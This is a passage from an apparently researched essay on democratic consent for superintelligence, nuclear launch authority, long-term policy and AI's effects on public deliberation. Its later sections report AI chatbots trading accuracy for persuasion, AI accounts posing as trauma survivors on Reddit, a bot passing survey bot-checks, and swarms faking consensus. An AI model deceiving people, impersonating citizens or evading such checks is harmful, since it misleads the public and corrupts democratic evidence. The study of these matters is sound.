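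The statement does not define public buy-in. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own poll, 64% agreed with their position and 5% favoured the status quo. The poll is evidence that buy-in is missing today, but it doesn't establish how to recognise buy-in later. People who oppose superintelligence now might accept it once scientists agree that it is safe, or might still reject it because they don't want to live alongside it.

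Each way of consulting the public would answer a different part of the question.

| Method | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | How many people favour lifting the ban now | Whether they would still do so after hearing the case against |
| Election | Who has authority to decide, and whom to blame | Whether people voted for the winner because of AI |
| Referendum | That a majority of voters accepted a particular proposal | Whether they understood it, and what they would accept instead |
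| Assembly | What a cross-section of people accepts after study, and on what conditions | Whether everyone else agrees |

An election would be the weakest evidence of consent. Towns in Massachusetts voted for both Reagan and a nuclear weapons freeze on the same day, and AI-related campaign spending in the 2026 midterms was only one influence on races decided by many issues. A poll is better at isolating the question, but people who answer one are not giving their consent.

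A government holding a referendum on whether to permit superintelligence would have to decide how much support counts as strong. If 55% vote yes on a turnout of 50%, fewer than 28% of eligible voters have agreed. British Columbia required 60% support for a new voting system, which a later government could have changed back. The case for a high threshold is stronger for superintelligence, because people who lose control of a machine may be unable to hold another vote. Supporters of rapid development could reply that a high threshold lets a minority block cures for diseases that kill people every day. That harm is real, but those who suffer it can still hold another vote on superintelligence.

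Following the Irish model, an assembly could first study the scientists' findings and then write the conditions for lifting the ban. Voters would accept or reject that text, and parliament would have to enforce it. This would meet Lafont's objection within one country, but it would not give anyone abroad a say. One signatory argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that only a global consensus would be enough.

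The vote would also have to come before a company trained the system, because people might not be able to take power back from a superintelligence.

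## Decisions that come too fast and harms that lie too far ahead

A nuclear launch is another irreversible decision, and Americans have never voted on who should make it. If missiles seemed to be on their way, the president alone would have to choose a response within minutes. Climate change poses the opposite problem, because the worst harm will come long after today's politicians have left office.

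### Under ten minutes

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, he needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council paper and cites a recent poll in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority.

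A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Satellites would detect the launch almost at once, but officers would need a few minutes to assess the warning and connect the president to his advisers. He would normally choose from a book of prepared strikes and prove his identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon's command centre could send out the order in about a minute, and land-based missiles could launch two minutes after their crews received it. Analysts estimate that this would leave the president less than ten minutes to take in the warning and decide.

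Warnings can be wrong. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and told the whole state that a missile was coming. The agency took 38 minutes to text a correction, longer than a missile from Russia would take to arrive. The military had detected no launch, so it knew the alert was false, but officers might find a similar mistake harder to dismiss in the middle of a war.

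This time pressure exists only when an attack seems to be under way. A president who ordered a nuclear strike first would face no deadline. Officers at the command centre would probably ask questions and call in the president's advisers, and the law would require them to refuse an illegal order. Greg Weaver, a former planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he worries little about a president going mad on an ordinary day, but that there isn't much protection against one who is erratic in a war. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to a changed order more often than to a refusal. The missile crews could hardly act as a check, because they would not know why the president had given the order. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews, and two are enough to launch.

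### Scarry's two brakes on war

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of aesthetics, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that people have to choose between nuclear weapons and democracy. She calls these weapons "out-of-ratio" because they let a very few people kill a very large number. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) sets out her reasoning. Under the American Constitution, Congress had to declare war and a great many citizens had to be willing to fight it. Scarry thinks citizens could exercise this second check even as soldiers under orders. Some 250,000 men deserted the Confederate army, and Winston Churchill complained after the First World War that his soldiers would not let him intervene in Russia. A leader can launch a nuclear missile without an army, so citizens no longer get the chance to refuse to fight.

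Presidents have also considered nuclear strikes when Congress had not declared war. *North Korea's new law is far from the only nuclear threat* (Scarry, 2022) lists Eisenhower, who considered them over Taiwan and Berlin, Johnson, who did so over China's bomb programme, and Nixon, who by his own account did so four times. The public usually learned of such episodes 30 or 40 years later, when it could no longer vote those presidents out.

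Scarry also blames the bomb for Congress's failure to declare any war since 1945. That is doubtful, because presidents had often sent troops into battle without a declaration before then. A more serious objection comes from the Yale law professor Paul Kahn, who argues in *Democracy Won't Help* that Congress can almost always stop a president from using force, but has no interest in doing so until the public turns against a war, which happens only when the war is going badly. Sagan and Valentino's survey, in which about six in ten Americans would have approved of bombing an Iranian city, supports him. Kahn gives good reason to doubt that a vote would restrain a president, but he doesn't show that one person should decide. A president who had to ask Congress would have to give reasons in public, and opponents would have days to answer them.

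*Bomb Control*, a review of Scarry's book in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that much of the hurry comes from land-based missiles. They are easy targets, so the president may feel that he has to fire them before an enemy destroys them. If the United States took them off high alert, he would have hours or days to consult others, because submarines could still retaliate. The speed is therefore partly a choice, but having more time would not prevent a president from deciding alone.

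### The deterrence reply

Defenders of the present system argue that its speed prevents war. An enemy who expects the United States to fire back before the first warhead lands has little reason to try a surprise attack. If Congress had to vote first, the enemy might hope to destroy the missiles, the command centres and Congress itself before the vote. Even people who want to limit the president's authority mostly accept this argument when an attack is already under way.

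They disagree about first use. One bill now before Congress would require congressional approval for any nuclear first strike, a requirement that about two-thirds of voters favoured in the Maryland survey. Another would make the defense secretary certify that an order for a first strike was valid and legal. Knight-Boyle objects that officials would argue, at the worst possible moment, about whether an attack was imminent. She concludes that sole authority may be the best system available while nuclear weapons exist, and takes this as a reason to abolish them. Her objection has force in borderline cases, such as when an enemy seems to be preparing to launch. It is much weaker when a president wants to use nuclear weapons to end a stalemate in the third month of a conventional war, because Congress would have plenty of time to meet.

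The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* reports that supporters of the present posture also say the president never has to launch on warning, because enough American weapons would survive an attack. If they are right about survival, the president has much less reason to decide within ten minutes, because the country could still retaliate the next day. Weaver has a better argument for keeping the missiles on alert. If America and Russia both took theirs off alert, each would race to ready them in a crisis, and whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. Submarines at sea would reduce that temptation but might not remove it.

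Scarry (2024), in *The Extortionist's Doctrine*, rejects deterrence altogether, drawing on General Lee Butler, who once commanded America's strategic nuclear forces. Butler argues that weapons intended for retaliation look to the other side like preparation for a first strike, so both sides keep building more. Deterrence also requires leaders who distrust each other to read each other correctly every time. The absence of nuclear war since 1945, which supporters of deterrence can cite in reply, is weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% each year, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of avoiding one for 80 years.

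### Thinking before the emergency

Scarry's earlier book, *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), is about what citizens can do when there is no time for discussion. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) explains that governments that declare an emergency usually assume people can either think or act, so they tell the public to stop thinking. Scarry replies that people do think in emergencies, through habits they formed earlier.

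*Three Models of Emergency Politics* (Honig, 2014) describes Scarry's examples. People trained to restart a stopped heart help a stranger at once instead of looking for someone in authority. Communities in Saskatchewan sign contracts to help each other in fires and floods, and hold training exercises every year. The contracts specify who brings which tool, because otherwise everyone might bring a shovel and nobody a rope. Switzerland committed to shelters for all its residents, while the United States built them for its leaders. Scarry observes that an American president fleeing an attack would need ordinary drivers to clear the road, though nobody has asked them to agree to this. According to The Christian Century, she also counts the constitutional rules on going to war as this kind of preparation.

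These examples support preparation, but governments already prepare constantly for nuclear war. Officers keep the American strike plans up to date and lawyers review them. The public has no part in making them, and preparing in secret can entrench a terrible decision. From 1957 to 1968, Knight-Boyle reports, standing orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson changed the orders after all the advisers at a meeting in October 1968 recommended it. American citizens could not have objected earlier, because they did not know the orders existed. In 2022 North Korea passed a similar law, under which its forces would launch automatically if foreigners incapacitated Kim Jong Un.

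Honig compares Scarry's view with that of Douglas Crimp, an AIDS activist. Nobody had rehearsed for AIDS, and the American government did little about it until people protested. Habits help most with dangers people have met before, so useful habits are harder to form for a new danger like AI.

### Rules with triggers for AI

Governments have more time to respond to a new AI system than to a missile, but often less than they need to pass a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and negotiators had to add such rules before they could agree on the text. Public debate will usually come too late as well if it starts only after each new system appears.

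The alternative is to set rules in advance, such as a rule against training a model that can copy itself to outside computers. The Ideas Letter's *Post-Technocratic Pathways for Responding to Emergencies* (2024) proposes something similar for pandemics. Citizens' assemblies work too slowly to manage an outbreak, but they could discuss beforehand what the government should do and which rights it must always protect. People might then comply more readily, and leaders would have less room to exploit the crisis. With AI, legislators can also set a limit more easily before a company has spent billions of dollars on a model that exceeds it.

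A rule made early may rely on the wrong measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly a third of that number to train a model that rivalled leading American ones. People can also prepare for the wrong danger, as Britain did before Covid when it planned for an influenza pandemic.

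Triggers can also go off by mistake. Suppose that one new AI model in 50 is dangerous, and that a safety test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test catches 18 of them, but it also flags 98 safe ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are real. If two teams must both flag a model before the rule applies, and their errors are independent, the share of real alarms rises to about 62%. But together they miss almost one dangerous model in five, instead of one in ten.

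With error rates like these, an automatic rule makes sense only if people can undo its effects. A company that paused training by mistake would lose money and perhaps its lead, whereas a mistaken launch under the orders of 1957 could have killed hundreds of millions of people. The best arrangement for AI would probably combine both methods. A trigger that the public had approved would stop training at once, until a body with time to examine the case decided to lift the stop. Someone would also have to review the triggers every year or so.

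It matters who sets the limits on AI risk. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. But a company that sets its own limit can change that limit when its next model is about to exceed it.

### Why politicians put off prevention

Even a president with plenty of time to think has little reason to prevent a disaster that will probably happen after she leaves office. If the chance of disaster is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it is about 96% over a four-year term (0.99^4), but only about 37% over a century (0.99^100). An expensive safety programme that halved the yearly risk would raise those chances to about 98% over the term and 61% over the century.

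| Yearly risk | Chance of disaster in a four-year term | Chance of disaster in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 39% |

The programme makes disaster 24 percentage points less likely over the century, but only two points less likely during the term of the president who starts it. Voters will most likely see four years without a disaster whether or not she funds it, so they will notice the tax that pays for the programme but not any disaster it prevents.

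In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with votes in presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. In the two decades they studied, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million a year on preparedness.

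The voters may have been less short-sighted than the title suggests. People whose houses have flooded know whether they received a cheque, but few people know that engineers have strengthened a levee, or whether the work was necessary. Voters may have lacked the information to reward good preparation. If so, an independent body that published what each government had done to reduce risks might change how some people vote.

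Elected governments sometimes accept costs now for benefits much later. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs compared pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States over more than a century. He found that governments invested when they felt fairly safe from defeat at the next election, when they were confident the investment would produce the intended benefits, and when institutions helped them overcome opposition from the groups that would have to pay. In 1997, for example, the Canadian government and most provinces agreed to raise pension contributions from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% within six years, so that a fund could help pay future pensioners.

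Survey experiments by Jacobs and Matthews (2012) suggest that people discount distant benefits largely because they doubt the benefits will arrive, and less because they are impatient. That doubt may be easier to reduce for pensions, where anyone can look up how much money the fund holds, than for nuclear war or AI, where a government can't show voters that its policy prevented a catastrophe.

### Offices for future generations

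Some countries have tried to correct short-termism by giving somebody the job of defending people who will live later.

| | In existence | Main power | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Could ask for time to examine a bill, which could delay it | Parliament appointed no successor when the first commissioner's term ended, and later abolished the post |
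| Hungary's commissioner for future generations | 2008–2011 | Could investigate complaints and take part in court cases | Parliament replaced the office with a deputy to the general ombudsman |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Since 1993 | Replies to a report on the future that the government writes once each term | Parliament made it permanent in 2000 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Since 2016 | Can review public bodies and make recommendations that they must answer | Has survived a change of commissioner |

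The two offices that could obstruct a government lasted about five years and four years, while the two that mainly advise have lasted much longer. We would expect this pattern if politicians tolerate offices that represent future generations only until those offices obstruct them. But four cases are too few to prove a rule, and Hungary's governing party was weakening other independent institutions at the same time.

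The Finnish committee has probably lasted because its 17 members all sit in parliament. They have learned a good deal about technology and climate change, but the committee rarely handles bills, so it is hard to find a law that would have been different without it. The Welsh commissioner's influence is easier to see. Sophie Howe, then the commissioner, opposed a motorway near Newport that was expected to cost about £1.4 billion, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister also gave the cost as a reason, so nobody can say how much her opposition mattered. When campaigners tried to use the Welsh law against a school closure, a judge called its duties "deliberately vague, general and aspirational".

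### Speaking for people not yet born

Tatsuyoshi Saijo, a Japanese economist, developed a method called Future Design, which asks ordinary people to speak for future generations. In 2015 residents of Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, met in groups to plan its future. Some groups spoke for themselves, while others imagined they were living there in 2060. Some of the latter wore ceremonial robes to help them stay in the role. Keishiro Hara and colleagues (2019) reported that the groups speaking for 2060 were more willing to start ambitious, long-term projects.

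Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues (2017) tested in a laboratory whether groups choose differently when one member represents those who come later. Groups of three students chose between a larger payment for themselves, which reduced what the next group could earn, and a smaller payment, which did not. The smaller payment was chosen by 28% of groups when no one represented the later groups, and by 60% when one of the three students was assigned to represent them.

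This is a large effect for such an easy change, but the students were playing for modest sums, and they could probably guess what the researchers hoped to see. The method also relies on the participants' imagination. Residents of Yahaba could picture the town's water pipes in 2060 fairly well, because pipes change slowly. People asked to speak about AI as residents of 2060 would have to invent most of the world they were supposed to live in.

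People who do not yet exist cannot elect a representative or dismiss a bad one. This is an extreme form of the problem Robert Dahl saw in rule by guardians, who are not accountable to the people whose interests they claim to serve. A representative with one vote for each of the ten thousand trillion people who might live on Earth could also outvote everyone alive. Representatives of future people should therefore have a right to be heard, and perhaps to delay a decision for a few months, but not to make it.

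Some claims about future people are easier to check than others. Future people will almost certainly need food and a tolerable climate, and scientists can estimate how a policy will affect both. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that a climate law left too many of the emissions cuts until after 2030, when making them fast enough would severely restrict the freedom of the young people who had brought the case. The judges could compare the law with estimates of how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit, and the complainants were alive to speak for themselves. Claims that people in 2300 would want to settle other planets, or would prefer wild forests to higher incomes, are much harder to check, and advocates who make them may be describing their own wishes.

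Parliaments could appoint two advocates for future generations who hold different values, so that each has an interest in pointing out where the other is guessing. They could also require advocates to publish forecasts, such as how much rejecting a flood barrier will have cost the country by 2045, for their successors to check. Where nobody can know what later generations will value, it is safest to assume that they would want to choose for themselves. Advocates should then concentrate on preventing what those generations could never reverse, such as extinction or an AI system that nobody can switch off. Even this advice is not neutral, because caution can also harm people alive now, such as patients waiting for a cure.

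## What AI systems do to public discussion

Advocates for future generations have to persuade people alive today, and AI systems now compete for the same audience. An AI system can argue with citizens, pose as one of them, or help run their discussions. Researchers have measured AI persuasion in large experiments, but they know much less about AI systems posing as crowds of citizens and have tested AI moderators mostly on small groups.

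### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models, the kind of AI that writes a chatbot's replies. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

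A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, while one told to present facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some persuasion techniques from psychology, such as reframing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point, which should ease fears that AI would win elections by tailoring its message to each voter.

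Extra training mattered more. In the best method, a model wrote at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Persuasive AI is therefore unlikely to remain limited to a few big companies.

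The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

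The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It is more likely that the false claims appear because a model pressed for a great many facts runs out of true ones. If so, an honest campaign could keep most of the persuasive effect by supplying enough true facts, but errors would not make a careless campaign less persuasive.

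Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots can change how people feel about candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles produced shifts of about ten points. Someone can move four points on the scale and still vote the same way, so these shifts are not changes in vote share.

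Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment. When the researchers asked people in Massachusetts about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the shifts in opinion again reached double digits. Few people have settled views on AI policy or nuclear strategy, which makes these questions more like the ballot measure than the presidential race. Chatbots may therefore be able to move opinion most on these questions.

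### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in 18,978 typed conversations. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in most groups could win £1,000.

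The table shows how much each group shifted opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
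| The same debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them afterwards, mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 and taken about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37.

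In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the researcher Jillian Fisher called it an open question why reciting facts makes chatbots more persuasive but doesn't do the same for humans. The 2026 experiments suggest that it does help humans, since those who made more claims were also more persuasive.

Persuasion of this kind is far from Joshua Cohen's ideal, in which the strength of the reasons decides the outcome. Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes gets a new one about every 25 seconds and has no time to check any of them. The total number of claims predicted a persuader's success better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also about as likely to think their partner had made things up whether few or many of the claims were false.

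In another experiment, people talked to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

The test conditions favored the AI, because canvassers usually work face to face and the software stopped everyone from pasting in prepared text. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect, and the effect on donations had disappeared.

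### From experiments to campaigns

The people in these experiments were paid to take part, and they read what the chatbot wrote. Nature Asia (2025) adds that the voters in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. A real campaign first has to get people to talk to its chatbot. Suppose it invites a million voters, 3% finish the conversation, and those voters' opinions move by 10 points. The average shift across the million is 0.3 points. If that shift then fades as it did in the 2026 experiments, where 14% of the AI's effect survived, about 0.04 points remain. An opponent with an equally good chatbot might cancel out the remaining shift.

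Researchers also disagree about how much conversation adds to AI's persuasiveness. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In the much larger British study of 2025, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

Reaching people is less of an obstacle for a company whose chatbot they already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and a slight bias in the answers would reach them. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The change was crude enough that users noticed it within hours, but they might have missed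 a subtler one.

In Engelsberg Ideas, John Tasioulas doubts that AI misinformation explains why people vote for authoritarian populists. He thinks people are, if anything, too sceptical of information that conflicts with their beliefs, and that they vote differently because their values and circumstances differ. He points out that American national income grew by 61% between 1980 and 2014 while the income of the poorest half grew by 1%. He also suspects the fear of AI misinformation is itself undemocratic, because it assumes other citizens are easily fooled.

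Tasioulas is probably right about the elections he has in mind, most of which took place before capable chatbots existed. His claim about scepticism fits the newer experiments less well. Among people who began opposed to the position the AI argued for, 48% supported it by the end of the conversation. But most of the AI's effect later faded, as we would expect if values and circumstances matter more than one conversation. People can worry about persuasive AI without having a low opinion of voters, because the AI's lead was almost as large among those who knew a lot about the issue (5.4 points) as among those who knew little (7.0).

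### Accounts that imitate a public

A campaign can also influence people by misleading them about what everyone else thinks. This doesn't require advanced AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student who supported net neutrality submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

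Investigators could spot many of those comments because the comments repeated the same wording. A language model can word each one differently. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators were less than two percentage points more likely to answer the students' emails than GPT-3's.

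AI accounts have also joined discussions unnoticed. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts' invented identities included a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual assault. The forum's users didn't know until the moderators told them. The researchers' draft paper claimed that the AI comments changed minds several times more often than human ones, but they never published it, so the claim has not been peer reviewed. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold typed conversations with the public.

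It is much harder to show that fake accounts change opinions on a large scale. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 American election. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the accounts' posts, and that exposure had no measurable relation to changes in attitudes or voting. Those accounts were less capable than today's. Daniel Schroeder and colleagues (2025) warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* that thousands of AI personas could soon coordinate, adapt to replies and create the appearance of consensus. They base this projection on what the technology can do, not on an election that a swarm has decided.

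False consensus is especially dangerous for deliberation because people already misjudge each other's views. Suppose 600 members of a local forum want AI development to slow down and 400 don't, and each posts once. If someone adds 500 fake accounts that each post once against a slowdown, 60% of the posts will oppose it. If members of the real majority then stop posting, the posts will give a misleading picture of members' views even without the fake accounts.

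Suspicion of fakes also harms public discussion. A senator who gets 10,000 letters about nuclear weapons can dismiss them all as machine-made, including those that constituents spent an evening writing. The nuclear freeze campaign didn't have this problem because it relied on marches and town meetings, where officials could see that the people were real.

A good poll can correct a false impression of public opinion, but AI systems can distort polls too. Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI system that filled in online surveys and passed 99.8% of the checks designed to catch inattentive people and bots. He calculated that adding 10 to 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 election. Surveys that anyone can join online are most at risk. AI systems would find it harder to infiltrate polls that recruit people through their home addresses,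 as NORC does, or citizens' assemblies that select members by post and meet in person.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Other researchers have tried to use AI to help people understand each other. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe a system they call the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

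Suppose five people disagree about lowering the voting age to 16. Each privately writes a few sentences giving a view and the reasons for it. A language model reads them and drafts several statements that might express the group's shared position. A second model uses what each person wrote to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system then combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule and shows the group the winning statement.

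The voting rule must handle William Riker's problem, since draft A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The system uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs and ignores the narrowest majority in a simple cycle like this one. Members then write criticisms of the winning draft. The model uses these and the original opinions to draft revised statements, which the system ranks the same way. Finally, members say whether they prefer the winning revision to the earlier winner.

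More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the trials. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. The human mediators were ordinary participants given the job, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a trained professional. Discussion through the machine also narrowed disagreement by about eight percentage points, which on an evenly split question is like four in every 100 people changing sides. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

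The members of these groups never spoke to each other. Each wrote to a machine and read what it returned, so nobody had to answer an opponent's question or admit a mistake in front of others. The system doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement. Statements that everyone accepts can also be too vague to help a legislature choose between two bills.

A more modest design uses AI to help people talk to each other. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a heated online political discussion an AI assistant that suggested ways to reword messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither side's policy positions changed, which is a good result for an assistant meant to stay neutral.

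### Trials with local governments

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which nothing depended on the outcome. Waves, a €1 million British trial, uses digital tools in consultations by two local councils. Demos, a think tank that helps run the trial, describes the first consultation in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. More than 1,200 residents of Camden, in London, answered a question about what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care. Organisers then randomly selected 41 of them to reflect the borough's population, and these residents discussed adult social care in three online sessions.

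A trained facilitator led each small group for part of the time, and for the rest members ran the discussion themselves while software prompted those who had not spoken. Some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Depending on the session, 83% to 93% of members felt they had opportunities to share their ideas in the groups without a facilitator. But one member reported that two people "hardly said a word", and several found even 10 to 15 minutes too long. Demos concludes that the case for doing without human facilitators is unsettled. The trial so far is better evidence about running many small groups cheaply than about letting AI draft their conclusions.

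AI is already commonly used to summarise what large numbers of people write. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, reports that AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use plan. He also warns that summaries tend to understate disagreement and leave out unusual views. In his example, 10,000 people comment on a transit plan and 200 of them worry about one immigrant neighbourhood, but their concern appears in the summary under "community impact". For catastrophic risks, the most important comment could come from a single engineer who has noticed a fault in a safety test.

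### Whether a prediction could replace the discussion

The Habermas Machine predicts what each member will think of a draft, and other systems rely on such predictions much more. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) describes one called Generative Social Choice, in which GPT-4 writes new statements and predicts how much each participant would support them. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Another team trained models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to stand in for individual voters. If a system could predict what citizens would think after studying a question, a government might use those predictions instead of asking citizens to study it.

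The evidence so far that AI can predict people's views is mostly about opinions they already hold. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built AI agents from the transcripts. The agents matched the people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. To predict what people would think after deliberating, a model would have to learn from people who had deliberated, and there are few records of deliberation about AI and almost none about nuclear strategy. Checking such a prediction would also require holding the deliberation.

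An AI system can also predict most people's views correctly but get the majority view wrong. Suppose 55% of citizens would support a limit on training larger AI models after studying the issue. If the system correctly identifies 95% of the opponents but only 80% of the supporters, it is right about 87% of people, yet its predictions put support at only 46%. Such one-sided errors are likely because the values built into language models differ from those of many of the people they would represent.

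A perfect predictor of citizens' considered judgements would avoid one of Tasioulas's three objections to automated democracy, which concerns raw preferences. But his objection that citizens might not have formed their judgements in informed debate would apply more strongly, because they would not have formed the predicted judgements at all.

Cohen calls a decision legitimate if free and equal people could agree on it after reasoning together. A defender of prediction could cite this definition because it doesn't strictly require people to have reasoned together. But Cohen wanted real institutions to copy the procedure, partly because having to justify an aim can change it. Charles Girard's doubt also applies, because if two assemblies with the same starting opinions could reach different conclusions, there may be no single considered view for a machine to predict.

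Tasioulas's strongest objection is that someone has to answer for the decision. If a system predicted that 60% of citizens would accept a 2% risk of catastrophe in return for faster medical research, and parliament acted on it, ministers could blame the prediction for any catastrophe that followed, and citizens could truthfully say that nobody had asked them. Simulated citizens are more useful for preparation. Organisers of an assembly could test a briefing on them to find confusing passages before real members read it.

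### How close AI should come to a decision

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali think language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They argue that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, and that automating these parts destroys that value. A citizen takes part in governing by arguing and voting, and she no longer does so if a model votes for her, even if it votes exactly as she would have. They also argue that, in practice, people who are unequal and disagree deeply can only be reconciled through fair and transparent procedures. The losers of an election can ask for a recount, but they have no similar way to check how a model combined thousands of opinions. Lazar and Manuali think the models can do more good in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

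Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for using AI to involve far more people in deliberation. Citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, so a country must currently choose between "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". They suggest that AI could ask people to reflect before they post, summarise thousands of contributions, and keep discussions civil. Each task costs little per extra participant, whereas human facilitators must be paid for every group. Cristina Lafont would have reason to welcome this, because her main objection to assemblies is that they leave everyone else out.

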